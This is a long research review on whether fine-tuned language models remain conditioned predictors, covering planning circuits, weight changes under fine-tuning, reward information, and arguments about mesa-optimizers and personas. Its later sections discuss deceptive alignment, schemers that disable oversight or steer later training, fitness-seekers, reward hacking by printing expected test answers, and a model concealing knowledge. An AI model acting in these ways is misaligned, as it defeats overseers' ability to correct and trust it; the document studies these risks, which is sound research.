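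| Model | Replaced at the rhyme word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. Replacing a single layer there redirected 63% of its rhymes at best, with an uncertainty interval of 48% to 78%. The interval is wide because Ma and Rui used just five pairs of prompts. In the early layers, the rhyme depended on the rhyme word. Around layer 30, that dependence fell sharply and the rhyme came to depend mainly on the line break. In the other models, a probe could easily read the information at the line break, but that information had almost no effect, and the rhyme still depended on the rhyme word.

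*What's the plan?* (2026) suggests that this route is not unique to Gemma-3-27B. In the older and smaller Gemma 2 9B, a feature for words that rhyme with "night" was active at the line break after the first line, before the rhyme was due, but not at the one after the second. Changing the activations at the first line break could change the rhyme. In Llama 3.1 8B, a similar feature was not active at line breaks, and changing the activations there did not steer the rhyme. Size alone therefore doesn't determine which route a model uses.

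These models perform the same task using different internal computations. They are weaker evidence than the paired networks in the previous section, because their output probabilities also differ. Ma and Rui measured only whether the final rhyme changed, so their results don't show that the rhyme influences the earlier words Gemma-3-27B produces. The results also don't show whether the model normally uses the representation at the line break or responds only when researchers insert a new one.

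The search for the parts responsible also shows how negative results can mislead. Replacing the output of any single attention head at the line break had no measurable effect, and neither did replacing the top three together, but replacing five at once redirected 46% of the rhymes. Researchers who stopped at three would have wrongly concluded that these heads did not matter.

### Training pressure and lasting goals

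The clearest case of search comes from a Sokoban network trained for reward, while language models trained mainly on prediction show limited planning. The training objective may not explain this difference, because the networks differ in other ways too. Playing Sokoban well requires some foresight, and its grid makes plans unusually easy to see. The chess network also learned to look ahead, although it was trained to imitate a distribution.

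Hanna and Ameisen offer a reason why the training objective might matter. If a model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant" in pretraining, the training text still supplies the correct "an", so the mistake only adds to the loss on that token. If the model gave "an" a probability of 0.1, that loss would be 2.3 nats. A model that learns from its own writing has to continue from its mistake. It must either write "a accountant" or find another word, and either could lower its reward.

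KL-regularized training uses the model's own replies, so on this hypothesis preference training would encourage planning more than pretraining does. Hanna and Ameisen also suspect that planning is hard to learn, because each task needs its own way of working backwards from the planned word. Models may therefore learn to plan only after exhausting simpler ways of improving.

A model might plan well without having a goal of its own. The planned word "rabbit" matters only until the end of the line, and the model would plan a different word for a different prompt. Goal-directed circuitry would steer the model toward the same outcome across many prompts, so finding one planned word would not show that such circuitry exists.

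Hanna and Ameisen suggest tracing the causes of broader actions instead, such as a refusal or a particular piece of advice. Investigators would first have to find a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to the action, then work back to the features that produced it. Little research of this kind exists, and few transcoders are openly available for models large enough to plan well.

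## What does fine-tuning change inside a language model?

A planning circuit in a preference-trained model may have come from pretraining rather than preference training. Researchers can check by comparing the model's weights, activations and skills before and after fine-tuning. The conditioning hypothesis fits best if fine-tuning mostly reuses what the model learned in pretraining. The before-and-after comparisons show a great deal of reuse, but also some abilities that the original model lacked, at least in usable form.

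The theorem predicts neither result, because reweighting texts doesn't require reusing circuits. At beta = 0.04, the target posterior multiplies the odds of a correct reply by about 72 billion, and a model might need a new circuit to answer correctly that often. A new circuit would therefore be compatible with the theorem, and would count against the conditioning hypothesis only if it served a goal of the model's own.

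### Toxic neurons that survived training

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, trained GPT-2 medium, a small, older language model, to write less toxic text. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of replies, without a separate reward model, to raise the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one.

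Lee and colleagues first looked for the neurons that push the model towards insults and obscenities. Each neuron in a feed-forward layer has one set of weights that determines what switches it on and another that determines what it then adds to the network's activations. The researchers trained a probe to recognize toxic comments, which it did with 94% accuracy, and searched for neurons whose contribution pointed in the same direction as the probe. On 1,199 prompts known to provoke toxic text, subtracting a single toxic direction from the last layer cut an automated toxicity score from 0.453 to between 0.245 and 0.305.

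DPO reduced the score to 0.208 but left the toxic neurons' own weights almost unchanged. The neurons became less active because tiny weight changes across the earlier layers added up to shift the activations away from the patterns that switch these neurons on. Multiplying the switching weights of just seven toxic neurons by ten raised the score to 0.458, about where it had started, with no loss of general fluency.

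So the model kept its ability to write toxic text, much as Korean and multiplication survived in the unlearning experiments described earlier. This is good evidence of reuse, but it comes from one small model and an easy case, because a model can stop doing something without building new circuits. Learning to solve harder problems might require them.

### How many weights change

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared the weights of publicly released models before and after preference training or reinforcement learning. Across seven training methods, between 68.5% and 96% of the weights stayed the same. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning directly from a pretrained model, 86% stayed the same after about 8,000 training steps. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model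 learns to imitate example replies, left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

Rounding may explain part of this. Mukherjee and colleagues counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001, and the models store their weights in a low-precision format. In that format, a weight near 0.01 can change only in steps of about 0.00006, so smaller updates can disappear when the model is saved.

In a second, more convincing experiment, Mukherjee and colleagues repeated two training runs but froze every weight that had stayed the same the first time. Every weight in each new model ended up within 0.0001 of its value after the original run. The new models' average test scores were slightly higher, at 41.9 instead of 40.3 for DPO and 72.2 instead of 69.8 for PRIME, a reinforcement learning method that also rewards intermediate steps.

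Lee and colleagues had suggested that the KL penalty keeps weight changes small and spread out. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the penalty barely affected how many weights changed. With the penalty and a limit on the size of each update, 69.8% of the weights stayed the same, compared with 68.8% without them. The training texts mattered much more. When a model learned from text similar to what it would have written itself, few weights changed, even in supervised training. DPO on unfamiliar text changed over 92% of them. These counts don't fully refute Lee and colleagues' suggestion, which was also about how far each weight moves.

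We can't rule out a new planner by counting the changed weights, because even a small share of a large model is a lot of weights. In one model with 8 billion weights, DPO changed about 1.5 billion, spread across almost every part of the model. That is over a thousand times as many weights as there are in the whole Sokoban network that learned to compare plans.

### How much information a reward carries

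A better reason to expect reuse is that reinforcement learning provides very little information. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), an article from an AI company, makes this argument for policy-gradient methods, which include PPO and GRPO. In these methods, the model writes a whole reply, receives one reward and updates its weights roughly as follows:

```
update = (direction that makes this reply more likely)
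         * (how much better than usual the reply scored)
```

The first factor depends only on the reply and the model's current weights, so we could calculate it without knowing the reward. Everything the model learns about the reward comes from the second factor. If that factor only distinguishes right from wrong, each reply provides at most one bit of information. A graded score could provide more, up to four bits if training distinguishes 16 levels.

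A right-or-wrong reward carries less information when the outcome is more predictable. It carries one bit if the model succeeds half the time, an average of 0.08 bits per reply if the model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, and none if it never succeeds. Supervised training provides roughly one bit per token, so a thousand-token text can carry about a thousand times as much information as one reward.

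In one Thinking Machines experiment, a model wrote 32 replies to each of about 10,000 mathematics problems. The rewards carried at most one bit per reply, or 320,000 bits (40 kilobytes) in total. The company estimates that DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from 5.3 million replies, which at one bit each is less than a megabyte.

If this estimate is right, a very small set of adjustable weights should be enough. Thinking Machines tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix W and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

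```
W' = W + c * B * A
```

At rank 1, the smallest setting, B is a single column and A is a single row. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix needs only 8,192 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million, and an 8-billion-weight Llama model needs about 3 million in total. On two sets of mathematics problems, reinforcement learning at rank 1 reached the same accuracy as training all the weights. In larger experiments with a Qwen model, both LoRA and training all the weights produced longer reasoning in which the model checked its work and backtracked.

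A rank-1 LoRA update can change every weight in a matrix, but all the changes follow a single pattern. In the fully fine-tuned models that Mukherjee and colleagues examined, few weights changed, but the changes followed almost as many independent patterns as the matrix allows. If both kinds of update can produce the same accuracy, we can infer little about what the model has learned from the number and arrangement of changed weights.

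A small amount of information can redirect large circuits because the reward only has to select among them. If the original model has a thousand ways to approach a mathematics problem, each depending on millions of weights, choosing one takes only about ten bits. The reward doesn't have to specify how the chosen approach works, because pretraining has already stored that in the weights. The first factor in the update then strengthens whatever produced the successful reply.

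By this argument, reinforcement learning is unlikely to add a large body of new knowledge. It could still add a compact new mechanism, because 40 kilobytes is ample space for a simple search program. A new mechanism might also need very little information if it mostly connected existing parts, such as a planner and an estimate of success. Thinking Machines notes that the information estimate is an upper bound and may apply only to policy-gradient methods. Reinforcement learning that also trains a model to predict its environment could get more information from each attempt.

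### Old features with new uses

If fine-tuning mostly reuses existing circuits, the original and fine-tuned models should share many features. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared Google's Gemma 2 2B with its chat version using a crosscoder. This auxiliary network describes both models' activations with a single list of features and gives each feature a separate strength in each model. A feature with zero strength in the original model appears to be new.

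A standard crosscoder found 3,176 such features, but most were not specific to the chat model. In some cases, training had reduced the crosscoder's estimate of a weak feature's strength in the original model to zero. In others, the crosscoder had used different features to represent the same information in the original model. An improved crosscoder avoided most of these errors and still found features specific to the chat model. These features responded to false statements by the user, questions about the model's own experiences and various kinds of request the model should refuse.

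These features affect what the chat model writes. Minder and colleagues took activations from the middle of the original model, added selected chat features and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured the KL divergence between the resulting next-token probabilities and the chat model's normal ones. Near the start of a reply, adding the more chat-specific half of the selected features reduced this divergence by 50%, compared with 6% for the other half.

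Chat-tuning may not have created these features, because the method can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that now responds to different inputs. For example, a feature for refusing a user's request might have begun as a feature for characters who decline requests in stories.

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found a clearer case of reuse. They studied backtracking, in which a model interrupts its reasoning, often with the word "Wait", and tries another approach. The reasoning model they used was a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on text from a stronger reasoning model.

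Ward and colleagues ran the original Llama model on reasoning texts and recorded its activations about 8 to 13 tokens before each time the text backtracked. They subtracted the average activations at comparable points in the texts to obtain a direction. Adding this direction to the reasoning model's activations increased its backtracking about as much as adding a direction taken from the reasoning model itself, but neither direction made the original model backtrack.

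The direction may represent something abstract, perhaps that the current line of reasoning is going badly, since it did not work by directly raising the score of words such as "Wait". The original model already represented this information, and fine-tuning apparently connected it to a new behaviour. That connection may be new even though the representation was reused, so whether the change counts as reweighting or construction depends partly on which component we examine.

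The direction explains only part of backtracking, because it was often present when the model didn't backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracked without it. Ward and colleagues also studied only one reasoning model, which had learned by imitation, so their result doesn't show that reinforcement learning reuses representations in the same way.

### Combining skills that the original model could not combine

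The best evidence that reinforcement learning adds something new comes from tasks that combine separate skills. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues (2025), who first taught models individual functions, such as f and g, but not the combination f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning then helped the models learn that combination and combine functions the same way in new settings. *Primitives and Paths* concludes that reweighting alone can't explain all the gains from reinforcement learning.

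*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports a similar result for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. The two skills were recalling facts learned in training and using new facts supplied in the prompt. Supervised training on each skill separately did not make the model good at questions that required both. Reinforcement learning on those questions did, and the ability generalized, but only when the model already had both skills.

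Other experiments found that a model can learn separate skills without learning to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning raised accuracy on one kind of geometry problem by nearly 70 percentage points, from 13%, and on pattern matching from 6% to 22%. But after a model had learned to find greatest common divisors and polynomial roots separately, it did no better on problems that required both. Training had rewarded only the separate skills, so it did not directly reward combining them.

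*Select and Improve* (2026) did reward combinations, using problems that chained several calculations together so that each result fed into the next. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five calculations improved accuracy only if earlier supervised training had included chains of two. This was true even though the model could do each calculation separately without those examples. *Select and Improve* acknowledges that this finding is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

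The difficulty of the first rewarded problems may explain the difference. If a model solves each problem in a chain and passes on the result correctly 20% of the time, it solves a chain of two in 4% of attempts, but a chain of five in only 0.03%. Successes on chains of five are then so rare that the rewards provide almost no information. Training on chains of two first might raise the success rate enough for training on longer chains to work. *Composition-RL* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on chains of two problems improved performance on chains of three. It suggests that the model may have learned to combine skills, or that rewarding the final answer may have made it more reliable at the intermediate steps.

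Success on a new combination of functions doesn't show that the model has a new circuit. Suppose g adds 3 and f doubles the result. To calculate f(g(5)), the model can write that g(5) is 8, read the 8 back and then write 16. Training might have left the circuits for adding and doubling unchanged and only taught the model to write down the intermediate result and use it. To find out whether training built more than this, researchers would have to compare the model's activations on such problems before and after training.

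### Would enough samples have shown the same ability?

Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning expands what a model can do or only makes it more likely to use abilities it already has. To investigate this, they let the original model try each problem many times and check whether it ever succeeds. Some studies found that the original model was more likely than the trained one to solve a problem at least once in many attempts. This suggests that training had narrowed the range of solutions without adding to it.

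Whether the original model appears to lack an ability depends on how many attempts it gets. A language model normally gives every possible text some probability, so with unlimited attempts the original would eventually write any solution. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, it has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. If it solves a problem once in a million attempts, that chance is about 0.03%, and the ability would appear to be missing. In both cases, the target posterior at beta = 0.04 would give a correct answer more than 99.99% of the time.

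Training can also reinforce successes that a test with few attempts per problem would usually miss. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will produce about 320 successes if it writes 32 replies to each of 10,000 similar problems. Training on each success strengthens the approach that led to it, which makes further successes more likely.

A correct answer may also come from a lucky guess or faulty reasoning, so counting correct answers can exaggerate what the original model could do. *Primitives and Paths* points out that an original model may have all the skills a problem requires yet never solve the whole problem. It cites a study by Qin and colleagues (2025) that separates planning a solution from carrying it out. In that study, reinforcement learning mainly made the models more reliable at carrying out solutions they already knew how to plan. On less familiar problems, the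 models hit what the study calls a "coverage wall" because their planning was weak.

Together, these experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can produce a new ability when the model has the component skills and succeeds at least occasionally in training. This is more than choosing between solutions the model already had, but the new ability still builds on existing skills.

### Do methods with the same optimum make the same internal changes?

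DPO and KL-regularized reinforcement learning provide a natural test of whether a shared target leads to the same internal changes. To see why they share a target, recall that we can work back from the target posterior to the reward, which is `beta * log(pi*(x) / pi0(x))` plus a constant. The constant cancels in the formula for annotators' choices. Replacing the target posterior with q, the distribution of the model being trained, gives

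```
s(x) = beta * log(q(x) / pi0(x))
P(x1 preferred to x2) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(s(x1) - s(x2))))
```

DPO adjusts q to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. It reaches the same target posterior as KL-regularized reinforcement learning if the formula describes annotators' choices correctly, the data allow all possible replies to be compared, the network can represent the posterior, and training finds the optimum. The reward model used for reinforcement learning must also be accurate.

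This agreement can fail when the data are incomplete. In the earlier example with replies A, B and C, suppose annotators compare only A and B. At beta = 1, DPO's best fit makes A 1.29 times as likely as B, as in the target posterior, but does not determine the probability of C. In reinforcement learning, the reward model would still score C by extrapolating from the other replies, and that score would affect the result.

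Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, compared four pairs of models. Each pair was a model with about 7 billion weights before and after further training, which used GRPO in two pairs, PPO in one and DPO in one. For each connection between parts of the network, they estimated how much removing it would change the model's loss on its own answers to math problems. They used only problems that both models in a pair had solved.

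In the models trained with PPO and GRPO, the average importance of connections generally rose and was less concentrated in a few connections. Measured on the longest excerpts from answers to a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the average rose by 20% in the PPO model and 13% in one of the GRPO models, but fell by 1% in the DPO model. Mukherjee and colleagues had found that only 19% of the same PPO model's weights changed, so changing a minority of weights can affect activity across much of the network.

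Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data. In PPO and GRPO, the model learns from replies it has just written, while DPO uses a collection of pairs of replies that developers update only occasionally or not at all. When Zhang and colleagues varied how randomly a model chose its words during reinforcement learning, the effects were consistent with this explanation. But they studied only one DPO model, and its starting model differed from those of the PPO and GRPO models, so the starting model or the training problems could account for the difference instead.

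*OI-Bench* (2026), which tests whether misleading instructions inserted among the options of a multiple-choice question can sway a model, also found that DPO and PPO changed attention differently. DPO concentrated its changes in fewer heads, while PPO weakened the original model's pattern more evenly across many heads.

Mukherjee and colleagues trained a model with DPO and compared it with a published PRIME model that had started from the same weights. PRIME had changed 59% of the weights that DPO changed, compared with 23% expected by chance, and DPO had changed 33% of the weights that PRIME changed, compared with 13%. The original model evidently influences which weights training changes. But two methods can change the same weight in opposite directions, so this overlap doesn't show that DPO and PRIME produced the same mechanism.

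None of these comparisons establishes that its models had the same target posterior, or that they came close to it. The differences could therefore come from different targets or from different ways of reaching the same one. A fairer test would train copies of one original model with DPO and with KL-regularized reinforcement learning, using the same known reward and the same beta. Researchers would first check both models' probabilities for many pairs of replies against the posterior, then test whether an intervention that changes one model's behaviour has the same effect in the other.

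## Could a model with goals of its own produce the posterior's outputs?

A network could match the target posterior on every prompt that developers try and still have an unrelated goal, if it produced the right probabilities as a means to that goal. The theorem can't rule this out. Researchers disagree mostly about how likely gradient descent is to build such a network when it starts from a text predictor.

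### Matching the posterior as a means to something else

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term mesa-optimizer for a model that developers select by one objective, here reward minus the KL penalty, but that optimizes for another, its mesa-objective. Training responds only to behaviour, so it can't correct a mesa-objective that produces the right outputs on the training prompts.

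Their most worrying case is deceptive alignment, in which a model performs well in training because it has worked out that training would change its objective if it performed badly. Such a model must care about outcomes beyond the next weight update, understand that training is selecting it and by what standard, and expect that selection to end at some point.

Avoiding correction is harder for a deceptive model under KL-regularized training than under training on reward alone. A model that sought only reward would always give the highest-scoring reply, and in the earlier example with replies A, B and C, training at beta = 1 would push it away from doing so. To avoid correction, a deceptive model would have to give the reply with no reward more than a third of the time, so it would have to account for the KL penalty as well as the reward. At beta = 0.1, this extra difficulty almost disappears.

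The danger lies in the rare or unfamiliar prompts discussed earlier, on which training does little to hold a model to the posterior.

In December 2025, Mallen and Shlegeris proposed a "behavioral selection model" of how AI systems acquire motives. They ask which patterns of computation in a network survive into deployment because of the behaviour they cause in training. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes three patterns that would survive equally well.

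| Pattern | Why it does well in training | What it might do in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | It aims at reward, or at having influence in deployment, for its own sake | Look for new ways to get what it aims at, including manipulation |
| Schemer | It needs to get through training to gain power for some long-term goal | Disable oversight or steer the training of later models |
| Kludge | It pursues a patchwork of narrower aims that paid off in training | Follow the same narrow aims, with little ability to carry out unfamiliar plans |

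A model following any of the three patterns would write code that merely prints the expected test answers if that earned reward, so catching a model doing this doesn't reveal which pattern it follows. The argument assumes that training favours a single best behaviour, and KL-regularized training does have a unique optimum. A predictor conditioned on high reward would reach that optimum too. The follow-up's author concedes that the theoretical model leaves out how an AI system's motives might change as it reflects on them, which could matter more than selection. The table therefore shows that behaviour alone doesn't reveal motive, but not how common each pattern would be.

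### How simple is the goal of predicting?

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger and colleagues argue that a text predictor is unusually unlikely to become deceptive. They consider two ways deception could arise. In the first, the order in which a network learns things matters. The network learns rough stand-ins for the intended goal, then comes to understand its training before training has corrected them. In the second, the order doesn't matter, and training settles on the simplest solution that performs well. That solution might be a simple long-term goal combined with a strategy of playing along, because this takes less information to specify than the intended goal.

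Both routes require the intended goal to be complicated. Any capable network needs a detailed model of the world whatever its goal, and the goal of predicting the next token adds little complexity to that model. The goal of satisfying human preferences would add much more, because the network would have to pick out those preferences from everything else it represents.

Suppose each extra bit needed to describe a solution halved the chance that training would produce it. A goal that took 20 bits more to describe than a deceptive rival would be about a million times less likely, while a goal of the same length would be equally likely. But nobody can measure these lengths in a real network, so the argument suggests that training favours the simpler solution but not by how much.

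A predictor must represent how the world produces the text it sees. Hubinger and colleagues call this mapping the predictor's "camera". The training text might fit both "whatever appears on these websites from 2015 to 2022" and "whatever process, real or simulated, is producing this input". The second description is more general and possibly simpler, but a predictor that used it might conclude that a distant AI was simulating its input and start predicting whatever that AI would show it.

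Ruling out simulated sources takes extra information. A deceptive model could avoid needing it by working out at run time which predictions would serve its interests. It would still need its own camera to track its objective, such as a count of paperclips if it wanted paperclips. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the outcome probably depends on whether that camera or a predictive model's camera is simpler, and they suggest collecting training data as straightforwardly as possible.

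They also expect pretraining to do little to encourage situational awareness, a model's understanding of its own place in the world, which deceptive alignment requires. When Jacob Pfau questioned this in the comments, Hubinger replied that situational awareness does help in pretraining, but less than in reinforcement learning, where the model acts directly in the world.

Preference training weakens this case. Suppose a pretrained model responds to a reward for helpfulness by predicting a very helpful agent. That prediction includes the agent's habits, history and mistakes, most of which don't increase the reward. Training might remove them and leave only the agent's core optimization process, which would then choose the model's outputs directly. The argument from simplicity is also weaker, because preference training has to store the condition in the weights, whereas a prompt supplies it.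 A complicated condition might take more information to store than a simple goal and a strategy for getting reward.

As a safeguard, Hubinger and colleagues propose mixing pretraining into preference training or using a KL penalty, so that the network must still be able to predict text in general. This should stop training from discarding the predictor, but it would not show that the predictor determines the output, because an agent could keep a predictor and consult it as it might consult stored facts.

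They consider the conditioning hypothesis much more likely to hold if the order of learning matters, because the predictive starting point then has more influence on the final model. The evidence that fine-tuning reuses existing features and that each reward provides little information favours that case. But this evidence comes from today's amounts of training, and longer training would have more chance to replace what the model started with.

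### Does counting possible goals show anything?

Another argument for deception is that very many long-term goals would give a model a reason to perform well in training, but developers intend only a few goals. If training picks a goal from among those that fit, the result seems likely to be a schemer. Joe Carlsmith examined versions of this argument in a 2023 report, *Scheming AIs*.

Belrose and Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalize. If a task has 20 possible inputs, each with the answer yes or no, and a network is trained on ten of them, there are 1,024 ways to answer the other ten, and only one is entirely right. If each way were equally likely, the network would have less than a 0.1% chance of success, yet networks regularly do far better on such problems. They also doubt that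 a network has a separate component for its goal, which training fills from a list of candidates.

The reply defeats any argument that counts all candidates equally. It doesn't defeat the simplicity argument that Hubinger and colleagues discuss, because that argument gives simple solutions more weight. A preference for simple solutions would also help explain why networks generalize. But the conclusion then depends on how much weight each solution gets, so both sides need to know which solutions gradient descent favours, and they can't learn this by counting solutions.

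Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, questions whether reward would become a model's goal. The policy-gradient update described earlier strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded reply, and the network need not represent the reward. A model rewarded for polite replies might develop a habit of politeness without making reward its goal.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* explains why reward-seeking is still a natural hypothesis. The goal is simple, and a model that has it doesn't need to reason about why reward is useful, whereas a schemer must work out that performing well serves some distant aim. If a reward-seeking computation arose, it would also increase reward on many kinds of task, so training would strengthen it often. Turner's argument shows only that reward-seeking isn't automatic, so it could still be common.

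In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) think the risk grows with capability. They argue that models trained much like today's could learn to deceive people for higher reward and acquire goals that carry over to situations unlike those in training. Training can strengthen only computations that the network already runs at least occasionally. This limit is only somewhat reassuring, because the original model learned from text by and about people who cheat on tests and flatter their superiors.

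### Can broad prediction remove standing preferences?

The most detailed argument that a predictor would have no goals comes from *FAQ: What the heck is goal agnosticism?*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The author calls a system goal agnostic if we can't describe it as having unconditional preferences about the outside world, and if a random sample of its behaviour has a negligible chance of being a dangerous optimizer. Such a system may still count as maximizing the quality of its mapping from inputs to outputs, but nothing else.

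A chess example shows how training might produce this property. Suppose a predictor learns from the games of an ordinary player and those of an antichess player, who tries to lose pieces. If the antichess player's preferences affect its predictions for an ordinary game, it might give the move actually played a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.9. That adds 0.59 nats to its loss, and gradient descent reduces the effect. Each preference therefore comes to depend on the context. With millions of authors, programs and data logs in the training text, hardly any preference could apply everywhere without raising the loss somewhere.

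This is a good argument about preferences that show in the training text, but a deceptive predictor would hide its preferences there, so the author treats that case separately. A hidden goal would have to develop while the model was still too weak to hide it, and training would work against it throughout. The author strongly doubts every step of the most plausible exception they can find. In that scenario, an optimizer inside the network handles many kinds of prediction and is easy to redirect. It would have to switch from predicting to pursuing something else before gradient descent could correct it, without predicting any worse.

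Another worry is that the model might come to want to predict well and so act to make its future predictions easier. In pretraining, it could only attempt this by distorting an earlier prediction. That would raise the loss on that token without lowering the loss on later ones, since the text that follows is fixed. Gradient descent would therefore discourage the distortion.

That last argument doesn't carry over to preference training, where the model writes the whole reply and is rewarded for the result. An early token with low immediate merit can lead to a higher reward later, which is what soft value measures. The author acknowledges this difference and says that a reward for correct predictions over a whole episode would permit a desire to predict well. But KL-regularized training rewards only what happens within one transcript. It doesn't directly reward actions that help the model in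 other conversations or after training ends, so it encourages steering without specifically encouraging the long-term goals that a schemer needs.

Preference training also narrows the range of behaviour, and the *FAQ*'s argument relies on that range being broad. Its author agrees that a network trained only to predict one particular human would not be goal agnostic, because it would act on that human's preferences everywhere. A model fine-tuned to play one helpful assistant lies between that network and the original model. The author suspects that assistants such as ChatGPT have become slightly less goal agnostic, since the assistant's values may now operate without an explicit prompt. A smaller beta allows a larger shift away from goal agnosticism.

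A system without goals could still cause harm. In the discussion under the *FAQ*, a reader described a system that is far better at inventing technology than at checking consequences and has no motive of its own to be careful. It might set off something irreversible that neither it nor its users would have chosen. The author replied that this would be accidental misuse by people who failed to specify a cautious enough agent.

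### Goals that belong to a predicted author

Some of the text a language model predicts comes from people with plans. To predict what a chess player, a lawyer or a fraudster writes next, the model has to work out what that person would do, which may require computing which actions would serve that person's goals. If so, the conditioning hypothesis predicts that researchers would find goal-directed computation inside the model. The planned rhymes described earlier are a small example of such computation.

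Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting text can be harder than writing it. Someone can multiply two large primes and write down the product followed by the primes, but a predictor that has seen only the product must factor it to know what comes next. Predicting exactly which mistakes a person will make also takes more than being prone to them. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who plays an error-prone character without being error-prone herself. Because the predictor's task differs from a human's, he would be surprised if the network thought as humans do.

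The actress example shows that a character's limits and aims need not be those of the system playing it. But the argument concerns the training task, and a reviewer objected that the title of Yudkowsky's post makes a claim about what the trained networks are. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* draws a similar distinction, pointing out that people, described at the same level, are predictors of their next sensation. In the discussion under his post, Yudkowsky narrowed his claim, saying he had meant to refute the idea that models trained on human text can't become more capable than the people who wrote it. The argument does refute that idea, but it doesn't establish whether the system playing the character has aims of its own.

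A pure predictor can also be dangerous because of whom it predicts. Suppose 10% of the original model's replies come from sincerely helpful characters, 0.1% from characters who only pretend to be helpful, and the rest from indifferent ones. A checker approves 90% of replies from the first two groups and 10% from the third. Conditioning on approval gives

```
sincere:      0.100 * 0.9 = 0.0900    share 49.8%
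pretending:   0.001 * 0.9 = 0.0009    share  0.5%
indifferent:  0.899 * 0.1 = 0.0899    share 49.7%
```

The pretenders' share has grown fivefold, but they are still 100 times rarer than the sincere characters. More training on the same check can't change that ratio, because both groups pass equally often. A network that implemented this conditional distribution perfectly would have no goal of its own but would still sometimes write as a deceiver, so the conditioning hypothesis could be true of an unsafe model.

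### Whose goal is it?

Users of an AI assistant usually meet one character rather than a random mixture. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, or personas, and that later training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. On this account, an assistant's apparent goals mostly belong to that character. The three work at Anthropic, which develops such assistants, and present the account as a useful model that may be incomplete.

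The best evidence for the persona account concerns how training generalizes. A model fine-tuned to write insecure code can start to give harmful answers to ordinary questions. This doesn't happen when developers train on the same code but change the prompts to ask for insecure code. The persona account explains both results as updates about what kind of character would write the code.

Suppose malicious characters insert a security flaw unasked half the time, and decent ones do so 1% of the time. One unrequested flaw then multiplies the odds that the character is malicious by 50. If both kinds of character comply equally often with an explicit request, a requested flaw leaves the odds unchanged. These odds come from a posterior over hidden authors, not the theorem's posterior over texts, and in this example they predict how behaviour will change on unrelated prompts.

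Interpretability research adds some support for Marks and colleagues' account. They describe a study by Wang and colleagues (2025), who found a feature in GPT-4o that is active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature made misbehaviour after fine-tuning more common, and weakening it made misbehaviour less common. Marks and colleagues warn that features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would bias the evidence in favour of their account.

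*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* makes the related argument that early exposure to concepts such as honesty makes them more likely to shape a model's motives. It also concedes that a system can understand a concept without being motivated by it.

Marks and colleagues set out several views of what else might have goals besides the Assistant.

| View | Source of goal-directed behaviour | Is understanding the Assistant enough? |
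|---|---|---|
| Operating system | The characters alone; the network only simulates them | Yes |
| Router | Partly a simple mechanism that chooses which character to simulate | Not entirely |
| Unfaithful actor | Another human-like character, who plays the Assistant and distorts it | No |
| Shoggoth (named after a fictional monster) | The network itself, which plays the Assistant for alien reasons | No |

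On the router view, a system can deceive even if none of its characters does. Suppose developers reward a model for denying any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. It could learn to answer as Alice in general but as Bob whenever someone asks about those Olympics. Bob would honestly say that he knows nothing about them. An investigator who examined each character for dishonesty would find none, although the system conceals what it knows.

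In its strict form, the operating system view holds that a fine-tuned model is still a pure predictor, which is close to the conditioning hypothesis. Marks and colleagues consider the claim that fine-tuning is simply conditioning "somewhat too strong" for the evidence. In one test, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin to choose the model's next task. Heads meant a harmless problem about dice, and tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions, including ones with the sides swapped, it favoured whichever side led to the task it preferred, while the original model typically gave each side about 50%.

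The Assistant wasn't speaking in that text, so its preferences had affected text beyond its own lines. This rules out the idea that training changed only how the network predicts the Assistant's replies, but it doesn't show that the network has goals of its own. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may leak into other text, or that the network may have learned to predict stories that go the way the Assistant would like. The second explanation is itself a kind of conditioning. Because every output distribution is a posterior for some reward, the coin results alone can't refute conditioning in general. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to find what inside the network raises the probability of "heads" and test whether it also steers other text towards the same outcomes.

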